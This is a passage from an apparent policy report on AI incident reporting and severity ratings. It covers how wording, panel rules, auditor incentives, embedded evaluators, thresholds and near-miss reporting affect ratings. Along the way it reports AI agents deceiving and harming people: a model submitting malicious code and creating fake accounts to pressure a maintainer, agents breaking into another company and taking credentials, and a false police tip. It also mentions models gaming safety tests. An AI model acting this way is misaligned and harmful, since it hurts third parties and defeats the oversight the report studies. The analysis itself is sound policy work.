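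Another case casts some doubt on the excuse that the models in Anthropic's four cases believed they were in a simulation. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, from October 2026, says that no harm resulted. When testers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. The models in Anthropic's cases might have behaved differently, but this result weakens their mistaken belief as an explanation.

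Anthropic called the model's conduct in the UK test "a severe form of dishonesty". This is the harshest wording in any of its assessments discussed here, and it deserves some weight. But a government body had run the test and knew what had happened, so Anthropic had less to gain from a mild description than if no one else had known.

Anthropic used a milder phrase, "unintended" actions, for the visa applications that a model submitted to the State Department and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The phrase is accurate, but it would also describe a minor mistake such as a typing error. Hoefer thinks the visa episode looks a lot like a federal "control incident", a label that draws attention to the boundary the model crossed. But the episode would probably get a 1 in every category on the MIT scale.

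Anthropic itself reported the visa episode to the government, which counts in its favour. But it was also about to file to go public, and a company in that position has reasons to disclose its problems before someone else does and to describe them as mildly as the facts allow.

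## Which designs make a rating harder to bend?

OpenAI, Anthropic and California's emergency office could all describe the incidents of 2026 in words that suited them without saying anything false. No design can stop that, but several can limit how much wording affects a rating. The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India, which changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors without changing the pollution limits.

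### Criteria that a coder can count

A threshold of "more than €1 million of damage" should be harder to bend than "serious harm to property", because the coder has to find out how much damage there was rather than decide what "serious" means, and anyone who wants a different rating has to dispute a figure that other people can check. The forensic experts shifted less towards their supposed client on the structured instrument, and Mylius found fewer mismatches in the MIT tracker's quantitative categories. But nobody seems to have compared versions of an AI incident scale with and without numbers, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

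Counting works less well for civil rights, because the number of people whose rights a system violated is a poor guide to how badly each of them suffered. Possible harm is even harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to game the existing tests. A scale can avoid some of this difficulty by using events instead of probabilities, such as whether the agent left its test environment or entered a system that belonged to someone else. OpenAI and its harshest critics would agree that both happened in the Hugging Face incident.

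Precise criteria move some of the dispute to the meeting where someone chooses them, and companies can send lobbyists there. OpenAI's proposed definition for SB 53 would have left out much of what its own agents did in July. But a dispute over criteria is easier to keep fair than a dispute over a case, because it happens in public, over a single text, before anyone knows the facts of the next incident. Ratings are made in many separate decisions, often inside the company.

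Companies know roughly what kinds of incident to expect, so they can tell which criteria would favor them. A robotaxi operator would gain from a threshold of five injuries, because most of its crashes will hurt one or two people. A chatbot developer would gain from a scale that counts only physical injury. People drafting a scale can reveal these advantages by applying each draft to the same set of past incidents and publishing the results. If a change of wording lowers the ratings of only the robotaxi cases, readers can see that it helps robotaxi operators. New criteria should also apply only to later incidents, so that nobody can rewrite a level to fit a case already in dispute. These measures don't resolve disagreements about values, such as how to weigh a breach of privacy against a broken leg, but a legislature is better placed to settle those than the people who rate incidents.

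### Separate scores and confidence labels

When an incident gets a single severity level, a company can answer a question about danger by talking about damage, as Waymo's safety officer did over the Austin school buses. Separate scores for harm done, harm possible and confidence in the cause make this harder. The Hugging Face incident might score low or middling for harm done, high for harm possible, and high for confidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It would then be clear that OpenAI's "warning shot" and California's "did not meet the threshold" refer to different scores.

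The GMF taxonomy's "known" and "potential" labels are a simple version of the confidence score. Mengesha and colleagues have a more detailed one for estimates of how much harm AI causes over time, which ties confidence to the kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
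| 3 | A range suggested by experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree |

A conclusion gets the confidence rating of its weakest input, so an analyst can't use one strong figure to hide a guess. Mengesha and colleagues treat the fourth tier as a valid finding, and when they tried to classify trends in AI cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they ended up assigning no classification.

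Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows why it helps to report the number of harmful conversations separately from the rate. They estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. A critic could cite the two-thirds rise in harmful conversations, while a developer could cite the fall in their share of the total, from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. Because the paper includes both figures, neither side can easily present its own as complete. The study concludes that chatbots became safer per conversation while exposure grew, but it gives that conclusion a weight of only 58.6 per cent, and gives 31.6 per cent to the possibility that the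 trends can't be classified.

Confidence labels give whoever holds the evidence a new way to influence how an incident is handled. If missing logs lower the confidence score, and a low score keeps an incident away from regulators, a company benefits from losing its logs. A scheme can reduce this incentive by recording who held the missing evidence and whether that party refused to share it.

### Hiding the commentary and showing the disagreement

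The MIT tracker's software rates severity from a bare list of harms, so words like "unprecedented" or "limited" can't influence the rating. Mylius designed it this way because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications, though he gives no figures for the improvement. The design fits the protest experiment, in which the story jurors had heard affected what they saw.

Whoever writes the list can still slant it. In the tracker, this could happen when the model first reads the full reports. The slant can come from word choice, since "a limited amount of data" and "credentials and four private code repositories" are both fair descriptions of what OpenAI's agents took. It can also come from leaving out facts that matter, as "one child, minor injuries" leaves out the car's speed and the school next to the road. The developer and the people it harmed could each check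 the list for omissions before anyone rates the incident, much as opposing lawyers sometimes agree on a statement of facts.

Independent double coding lets readers see how much a rating depends on the coder, but only if the scheme publishes both ratings. If it publishes only the label that the two coders settle on, readers can't see whether one of them consistently leans. Suppose one coder comes from industry and the other from a campaign group, and they give different ratings to 20 incidents. If neither leans, the industry coder should give the lower rating about ten times. By chance alone, that coder would give the lower rating 15 or more times only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a lean, though it wouldn't show which coder was closer to the truth. The method also fails when both coders lean the same way, because their agreement makes a biased rating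 look correct.

Ratings also need to change as facts arrive. Japan raised its rating of Fukushima from 4 to 7 within about a month, and because each step was public, outsiders could argue about the reasons. An incident record should keep the old rating and show when each change was made, what new evidence supported it and who requested it, which makes a quiet downgrade much harder. But interested parties will request only the revisions that help them, and a large company can send far more requests than a bereaved family. Reviews at fixed dates, requested or not, would partly correct for this. It is not yet known how much revision logs improve accuracy.

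### AI models as coders

Mylius automated the MIT tracker mainly because there could soon be too many incidents for people to read. Software can also re-rate old incidents when a taxonomy changes. Swapping the company's name in a report to test for bias works better on a model than on a person, because a model can rate the second version without any record of the first.

The model's maker may still have an interest in the rating. The model can be biased without anyone intending it, since it may have learned about an incident partly from its maker's own account. A tracker can compare ratings from several makers' models. This would help when one company's interest differs from the others', as when Anthropic's model rates an OpenAI incident. It would help less with a bias the makers share, such as a wish for AI incidents in general to look minor.

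If a company knows which AI model will rate its incident report, it can test twenty wordings on that model and submit the one with the lowest score, which it can't do with a human coder. Rating from a checked list of facts would limit this. So would keeping the model's exact instructions secret, though that makes the ratings harder for outsiders to reproduce. People should also recheck a random sample of the ratings, because the evidence that models match human coders is still limited.

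### Why a panel should take the median

A panel's ratings can be combined by taking the mean or the median, which is the middle rating. Suppose five members honestly rate an incident 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The mean and the median are both 3. If the two who said 4 want a higher result and say 5 instead, the mean rises to 3.4, but the median stays at 3. Under the mean, anyone who disagrees with the result can gain by exaggerating, and members who expect others to exaggerate have a reason to do the same.

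Moulin proved a general version of this in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). His result applies when each member has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. If a member reports her favourite level, 4, and the median is 3, changing her rating to anything from 3 to 5 leaves the median at 3. Going below 3 lowers the median to 2, which she likes even less. She therefore can't do better than report 4, and the same reasoning applies whatever the other members report.

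The median also suits a severity scale because it uses only the order of the levels. The mean assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but few scales are defined to have equal steps.

Moulin also showed that a panel can add fixed votes without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. A regulator that would rather overrate than underrate could add two permanent votes for level 5. The ratings in the example become 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the median rises from 3 to 4. Because the fixed votes are part of the published rule, people can argue about how much caution to build in.

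Moulin's proof is about the rating members want, which may differ from the one they believe is correct. If a member's favourite level is the one that suits her employer, she has no reason to report anything else under the median. If one of the members who honestly favoured 4 takes a bribe to say 1, the median falls from 3 to 2, while the mean falls only to 2.4. If three of the five share a motive to say 1, the median is 1 whatever the other two think.

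A panel whose members share a motive can produce a more biased rating than a single biased coder. By the earlier estimate from the forensic experiment, a coder on the developer's side would rate a borderline incident above a threshold on a subjective scale 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coder with no stake. The table shows how often the median rating of five coders would be above the threshold if they rated independently.

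| Panel of five | Median above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Five with no stake | 50% |
| One on each side, three with no stake | 50% |
| Three on the developer's side, two with no stake | 34% |
| Five on the developer's side | 25% |

The median cancels opposing motives but amplifies shared ones, so it matters a great deal who chooses the panel.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system, which ran for two years.

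Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, so a factory could no longer reward a favourable report. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while re-checks found that about 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better firms. Factories under the new system also cut their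 pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

Anyone with the right instrument could check the particulate limit, so measurable criteria are not enough when the rater is willing to invent the measurement. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't establish how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the re-checks.

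AI companies still mostly choose their own assessors. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat's central fund would be fairly easy to copy, but randomly assigning assessors would be harder, because few organisations can do this work and METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

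The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A factory keeps polluting, so an engineer can return a few weeks later and measure again. But an AI incident happens once, and the only full record may be on the company's own servers.

### Who controls the facts?

Even a panel that has no stake in the rating and is paid centrally can rate only the facts it receives. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and gains if companies accept this argument, but the argument is good because most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

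After the incident, both companies promised outsiders something like an employee's access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These teams mainly examine how models behave and how well the company monitors them. Their job is not to rate incidents, but their terms are the best available guide to what an outside rater could expect.

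The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

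| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests |
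| What the company can remove or ask to remove | Any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about internal-only models |
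| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also emphasises METR's freedom from a veto. That freedom is valuable but limited. In its November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise with four companies, including Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the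 companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

Access let METR catch a case of convenient wording. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in its private report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, and an outsider without the private report could not have known how much the choice between them mattered.

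OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

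In the July incident, an assessor under Transluce's terms could not have published any results about the unreleased model behind most of the attack. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee had revealed that staff let the test continue after the June alarm, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof before publishing this.

The assessors also depend on the company in other ways. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff, partly to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

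Showing the full evidence to someone else who can check it can protect trade secrets without asking the public to take a rating on trust. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can check Transluce's reasoning, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. A parliamentary committee would be more independent of the company. On 27 November, the chair of the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

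## How can a rating trigger action without becoming the thing fought over?

The more that depends on a rating, the harder people will fight over it. If a rating of 4 leads to a suspension and a 3 leads to nothing, a developer has a strong reason to argue for the 3. One remedy is to spread the consequences over several steps, requiring very little evidence for a minor step and much more for a severe one.

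### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an official must decide whether to act on an incident that has a probability *p* of being serious. Acting on a minor incident is a false alarm, which costs *F*. Ignoring a serious one is a miss, which costs *M*. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

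If missing a serious incident does 50 units of harm and an unnecessary report does 1, reporting is justified once the probability that the incident is serious exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If an unnecessary suspension does 20 units of harm, suspension is justified only above 20/70, or about 29 per cent. The two actions therefore need different thresholds. If both used 2 per cent, regulators would suspend products over incidents that were almost certainly minor. If both used 29 per cent, regulators would not hear about incidents with a one-in-four chance of being serious.

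The next table adds two intermediate steps, again with invented costs. It applies the rule to the raters from the earlier example, where one incident in five was serious.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Probability needed | Ratings that justify the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice to a regulator | 1 | 2% | Any rating from any of the raters |
| Full report with logs | 5 | 9% | "Serious" from anyone, or "minor" from a developer |
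| Independent investigation | 12 | 19% | "Serious" from anyone |
| Suspension | 20 | 29% | "Serious" from a coder with no stake, or from a developer that isn't seeking publicity |

With these numbers, the rating doesn't affect the short notice, so nobody gains at that step by distorting it. A developer that says "minor" still has to hand over its logs, because its rating lowers the probability only slightly. A campaigner who says "serious" can trigger an investigation but not a suspension. People will still fight over the upper steps, because a developer can avoid an investigation or a suspension by saying "minor" instead of "serious", though it can't avoid the notice or the full report.

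The rule depends heavily on how common serious incidents are. If "incident" includes every wrong answer a chatbot gives, so that only one in 100 is serious, an incident that the developer in the example rates "minor" has a 0.7 per cent probability of being serious. That is too low even for a notice. A regulator therefore needs to screen events first with a factual test, such as whether a car struck a pedestrian. *M* should also include only the harm that the step would prevent, so it is zero for a notice that nobody reads.

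The two costs also fall on different people, since the company pays for the report and the public suffers most of the harm from a miss. If a missed report costs the company only 2, because a fine is unlikely, the company will not report until the probability exceeds one third. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file, which would lower *F*. Larger fines or more frequent checks would raise the company's cost of a miss.

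Arnold and Llerena's proposal is much like the rule but doesn't use a formula. They would apply light duties to a wide range of incidents and keep today's narrow categories for onerous ones. They point out that nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception, or raised the risk of catastrophe, without the facts a report is supposed to supply. Where a quick report would interfere with containing the incident, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough account later.

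*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. This gets urgent news to officials quickly, but the deadline depends on a rating that the company must choose when it knows least about the incident. A company that wants two more weeks can call the incident benign. Setting one short deadline for the first notice of any incident would remove that incentive.

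### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of triggers would catch real incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, drawing on existing AI laws and on rules from health, finance and other fields. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing law exclude the incident, for example because it was military?
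3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of its model? Any of these escalates the incident at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor rates them as a group.
5. Has harm in one of the MIT tracker's categories reached level 4 or 5?
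6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that other systems or countries may share?

Each incident leads to one of three decisions. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The team asked which criterion would have flagged each of ten incidents, and on what evidence available at the time. It then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

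| Incident | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Escalated immediately |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak, assessed as a group |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss: researchers got in within three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens |
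| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Many small harms, assessed as a group |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmation that AI was involved |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it |
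| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents that crossed borders |
| Network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Ten major chatbots repeated its claims 33 per cent of the time in one audit |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The deepfake and chatbot cases had not reached level 4 in any category. They escalated only because the team grouped the harms and judged the total severe. Escalating them seems right, but it depended on the assessors' judgement, and an assessor from xAI or OpenAI might have judged differently.

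The ricin case also shows a weakness in the procedure, which discards an incident at the first question if nobody can confirm that AI was involved. Often only the developer could confirm it, so a developer could get an incident discarded by keeping quiet about its logs. It would be safer to hold such a case open until someone has asked for the records.

Because the people who wrote the criteria also judged the results, the test can reveal gaps but can't show how many serious incidents the criteria would miss. Measuring that would require a separate panel to decide beforehand which incidents should be escalated. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might make some of the judgement calls differently.

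They trace under-detection to four patterns in the design of current rules:

- **The trigger waits for confirmed harm.** A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never find out what that person did next.
- **Assessors rate each incident alone.** One fake image might rate a 2 or 3, while millions of them together reach 4 or 5.
- **The threshold doesn't work in practice.** A developer can't search its data for an "infringement of obligations" under all the relevant EU laws. California's 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to count, but they exclude a data breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 people.
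- **The rules expect a single event.** Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show mental-health risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no clear start, so there may never be a day on which an incident occurs.

Better triggers alone won't fix this, because a trigger needs definitions, and the definitions need data that somebody actually holds.

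### Events that always count

Under the World Health Organization's health regulations, as Gomez and colleagues describe them, a country must report even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, without waiting for more people to fall ill. Gomez and colleagues base their third criterion on this rule. They think such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

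An interested party can't argue that one case of smallpox is too mild to report, but it can avoid testing for smallpox. An AI company could similarly avoid looking for signs that someone had copied its weights. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Rules that list reportable events therefore also need to require companies to look for them.

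The company can also dispute whether the event fits the list, because no laboratory test can confirm "loss of control" as one can confirm smallpox. Even a fairly technical exception can let a company avoid reporting. Some US states didn't require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used the exception even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 per cent, according to a study Wei and Heim cite.

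Campaigners, by contrast, are tempted to keep adding events to the list until it includes almost everything. Publicly testing each addition against past incidents would show how many reports it would have produced and how many of those incidents turned out to matter.

### Grouping related incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine small incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule for AI by allowing three kinds of shared cause: a technical fault, a model capability, or the context in which people use the model.

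When losses are added together by root cause, the parties have a reason to fight over the cause. Suppose a faulty model causes 150 losses of €1,000 each, and the reporting threshold is €100,000. If the company attributes all the losses to the model, the total is €150,000 and it must report them. If it attributes 75 to the model and 75 to careless users, each group totals €75,000 and it doesn't have to report either. It could also release a small update halfway through and treat the losses before and after it as separate problems. A critic can do the reverse by grouping unrelated failures under a cause as broad as "inadequate safeguards".

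A cruder rule might be harder to manipulate. Regulators could provisionally group all similar harms involving the same model family within a 90-day period, and require the company to provide evidence before splitting a group. Some groups would be too large, but the company would have to disclose its data to show that.

### Numbers, and the space just below them

DORA also uses numerical thresholds, including more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more EU countries affected, and a financial impact above €100,000. These can be measured, unlike "serious", and are easier to reach than 50 casualties, which few incidents will cause.

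Vague thresholds encourage evasion. Wei and Heim report that when US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied defects and gave regulators misleading answers. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied.

Numerical thresholds make a rating harder to dispute, but they give parties an incentive to report estimates just below the line. The Gujarat experiment found many false pollution readings just under the legal limit. Regulators could look for the same pattern in AI incidents. Suppose 40 incidents have damage estimates close to a threshold of €1 million, and honest estimates would fall on either side about equally often. By chance, 30 or more would fall below the line only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

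Clustering just below a threshold can result from honest effort as well as cheating. A company that works through the night and restores a service in 23 hours stays under a 24-hour threshold by doing what regulators want. In Gujarat, the re-checks let the researchers tell false readings from real improvements. A regulator can't look for clustering if companies report only the incidents above the threshold, so it would need at least a short notice of those below it.

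Agreeing on the threshold for action can take years. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but that four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

### Alarms on abnormal rates

For harms that never stop, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, a trigger based on the presence of harm would either fire constantly or never fire. Banks have a similar problem with fraud. They expect some losses, compare them with a baseline, and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for AI by agreeing on categories of harm, monitoring them continuously, and then setting a level or rate of increase that requires action. They acknowledge that too few incidents have been recorded so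 far for good baselines, and that private developers hold most conversation data.

A developer could avoid setting off an alarm based on recent averages by starting with a high baseline or letting harm grow slowly. Suppose the alarm sounds when a month's total is more than 20 per cent above the average for the previous 12 months. If harm grows by 2 per cent a month, each month's total is only about 13 per cent above that average, so the alarm stays silent while harm doubles roughly every three years. A second alarm, set at a fixed monthly total, would catch this growth.

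Whether an alarm is based on a total or a rate also matters. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that, for chatbots and self-harm, the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds while their share of all conversations fell. A developer given the choice would ask for an alarm based on the share, which it could also lower by counting more harmless conversations.

Alarms based on public trackers are also unreliable because the number of recorded cases can change when the harm does not. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it, and then a database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, fewer than 2 per cent reach the database. If press attention then raises one pass rate from 50 to 75 per cent, the number of recorded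 cases rises by half. A company can lower the number by looking less hard for harm. Slow, diffuse harm, which these alarms would be meant to catch, is the least likely to pass the filters.

Outsiders can manipulate the count more directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers using the absence of incidents as weak evidence that countries could relax a treaty limiting AI development, but warns that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause incidents. On a smaller scale, a competitor could organise a wave of complaints about a rival's chatbot. An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry into the figures before any penalty.

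### What older systems show about near misses

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Near misses can provide far more data than accidents. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent minor harm and 82 per cent none. By another estimate, near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1.

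Aviation shows that a system can cope with many reports. NASA has run a voluntary reporting scheme for the US aviation regulator since 1975 and had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish people. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, which helps people trust the scheme.

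The same model failed on the railways, where NASA also runs the scheme. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. AI may be closer to rail than to aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely, keep technical details secret, and have almost none of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other programmes.

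Too many reports can still do harm. Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value swamp a system. Staff then have to choose which reports to read, and whatever they use to choose becomes a new threshold, as the "death" label may be in the US medical device database. Duplicate requirements add to the burden. In the US, 22 federal agencies together have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents. Reporting is simpler for chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious shipping, because one US Coast Guard centre takes the reports and passes each to the right agency.

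A party can abuse near-miss reporting by hiding one alarming case among hundreds of trivial ones, or by describing real damage as a near miss to get milder treatment. A critic can describe almost any error as a disaster narrowly avoided. Random checks would help with all of these. The developer described earlier called 84 incidents "minor" when 12 of them were serious. An inspector who checked eight of the 84 at random would find at least one of the serious ones about 73 per cent of the time, without having to trust anyone's rating. But this works only if the inspector knows that all 84 exist.

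### Compulsory reports or voluntary sharing?

In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made seven recommendations for reporting laws:

- include near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible
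- specify which data developers must keep
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- require companies to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry

The Frontier Model Forum, writing before the Hugging Face incident, prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It says that vague duties lead companies to report different things, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though a company already knows the cause. It also doesn't want sharing information with other developers to create a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less.

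The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear exactly how members implement and use the agreement. Even if the agreement works well for members, outsiders can't use it to judge how often things go wrong.

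AI companies, the companies their agents had attacked, and outside researchers voluntarily disclosed many of the 2026 incidents. Even so, *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that the public record still contains mainly what developers choose to publish. It also argues that reporting systems should count the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures, because otherwise nobody can tell how often the safeguards work.

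The error-cost rule suggests a compromise on near misses, which is for companies to report them in a standard quarterly file. Suppose 1 report in 100 turns out to matter. If companies send reports individually at a cost of 1 each, the threshold is 2 per cent, so the reports aren't worthwhile and the Forum's objection is sound. A quarterly file might cut the cost to 0.2 each, which would lower the threshold to 0.4 per cent and make the reports worthwhile. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for many events, because engineers can then deal with a problem before they write about it. Sharing an incident with competitors should neither create nor remove a duty to report it, which would accommodate the Forum's point about voluntary sharing.

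The industry isn't united. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that it asked California in August to strengthen its law.

California defends its narrow trigger by saying the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident. That is a good argument against applying a burdensome duty to all of them, but a much weaker one against requiring a short notice when hundreds of agents break into another company, because even a small chance that the event is serious would justify the effort. Under the current system, officials also can't tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing qualified or that companies judged their incidents too generously. At the hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear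 to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local.

A regulator's power to demand information can partly make up for a narrow reporting trigger. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's Attorney General, who was already investigating OpenAI over the hack, served the company with a subpoena. OpenAI therefore gained less from staying below the reporting threshold than it might have expected. But officials can investigate only incidents they have heard about, and they may choose targets for political reasons.

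### Safe harbours and independent investigators

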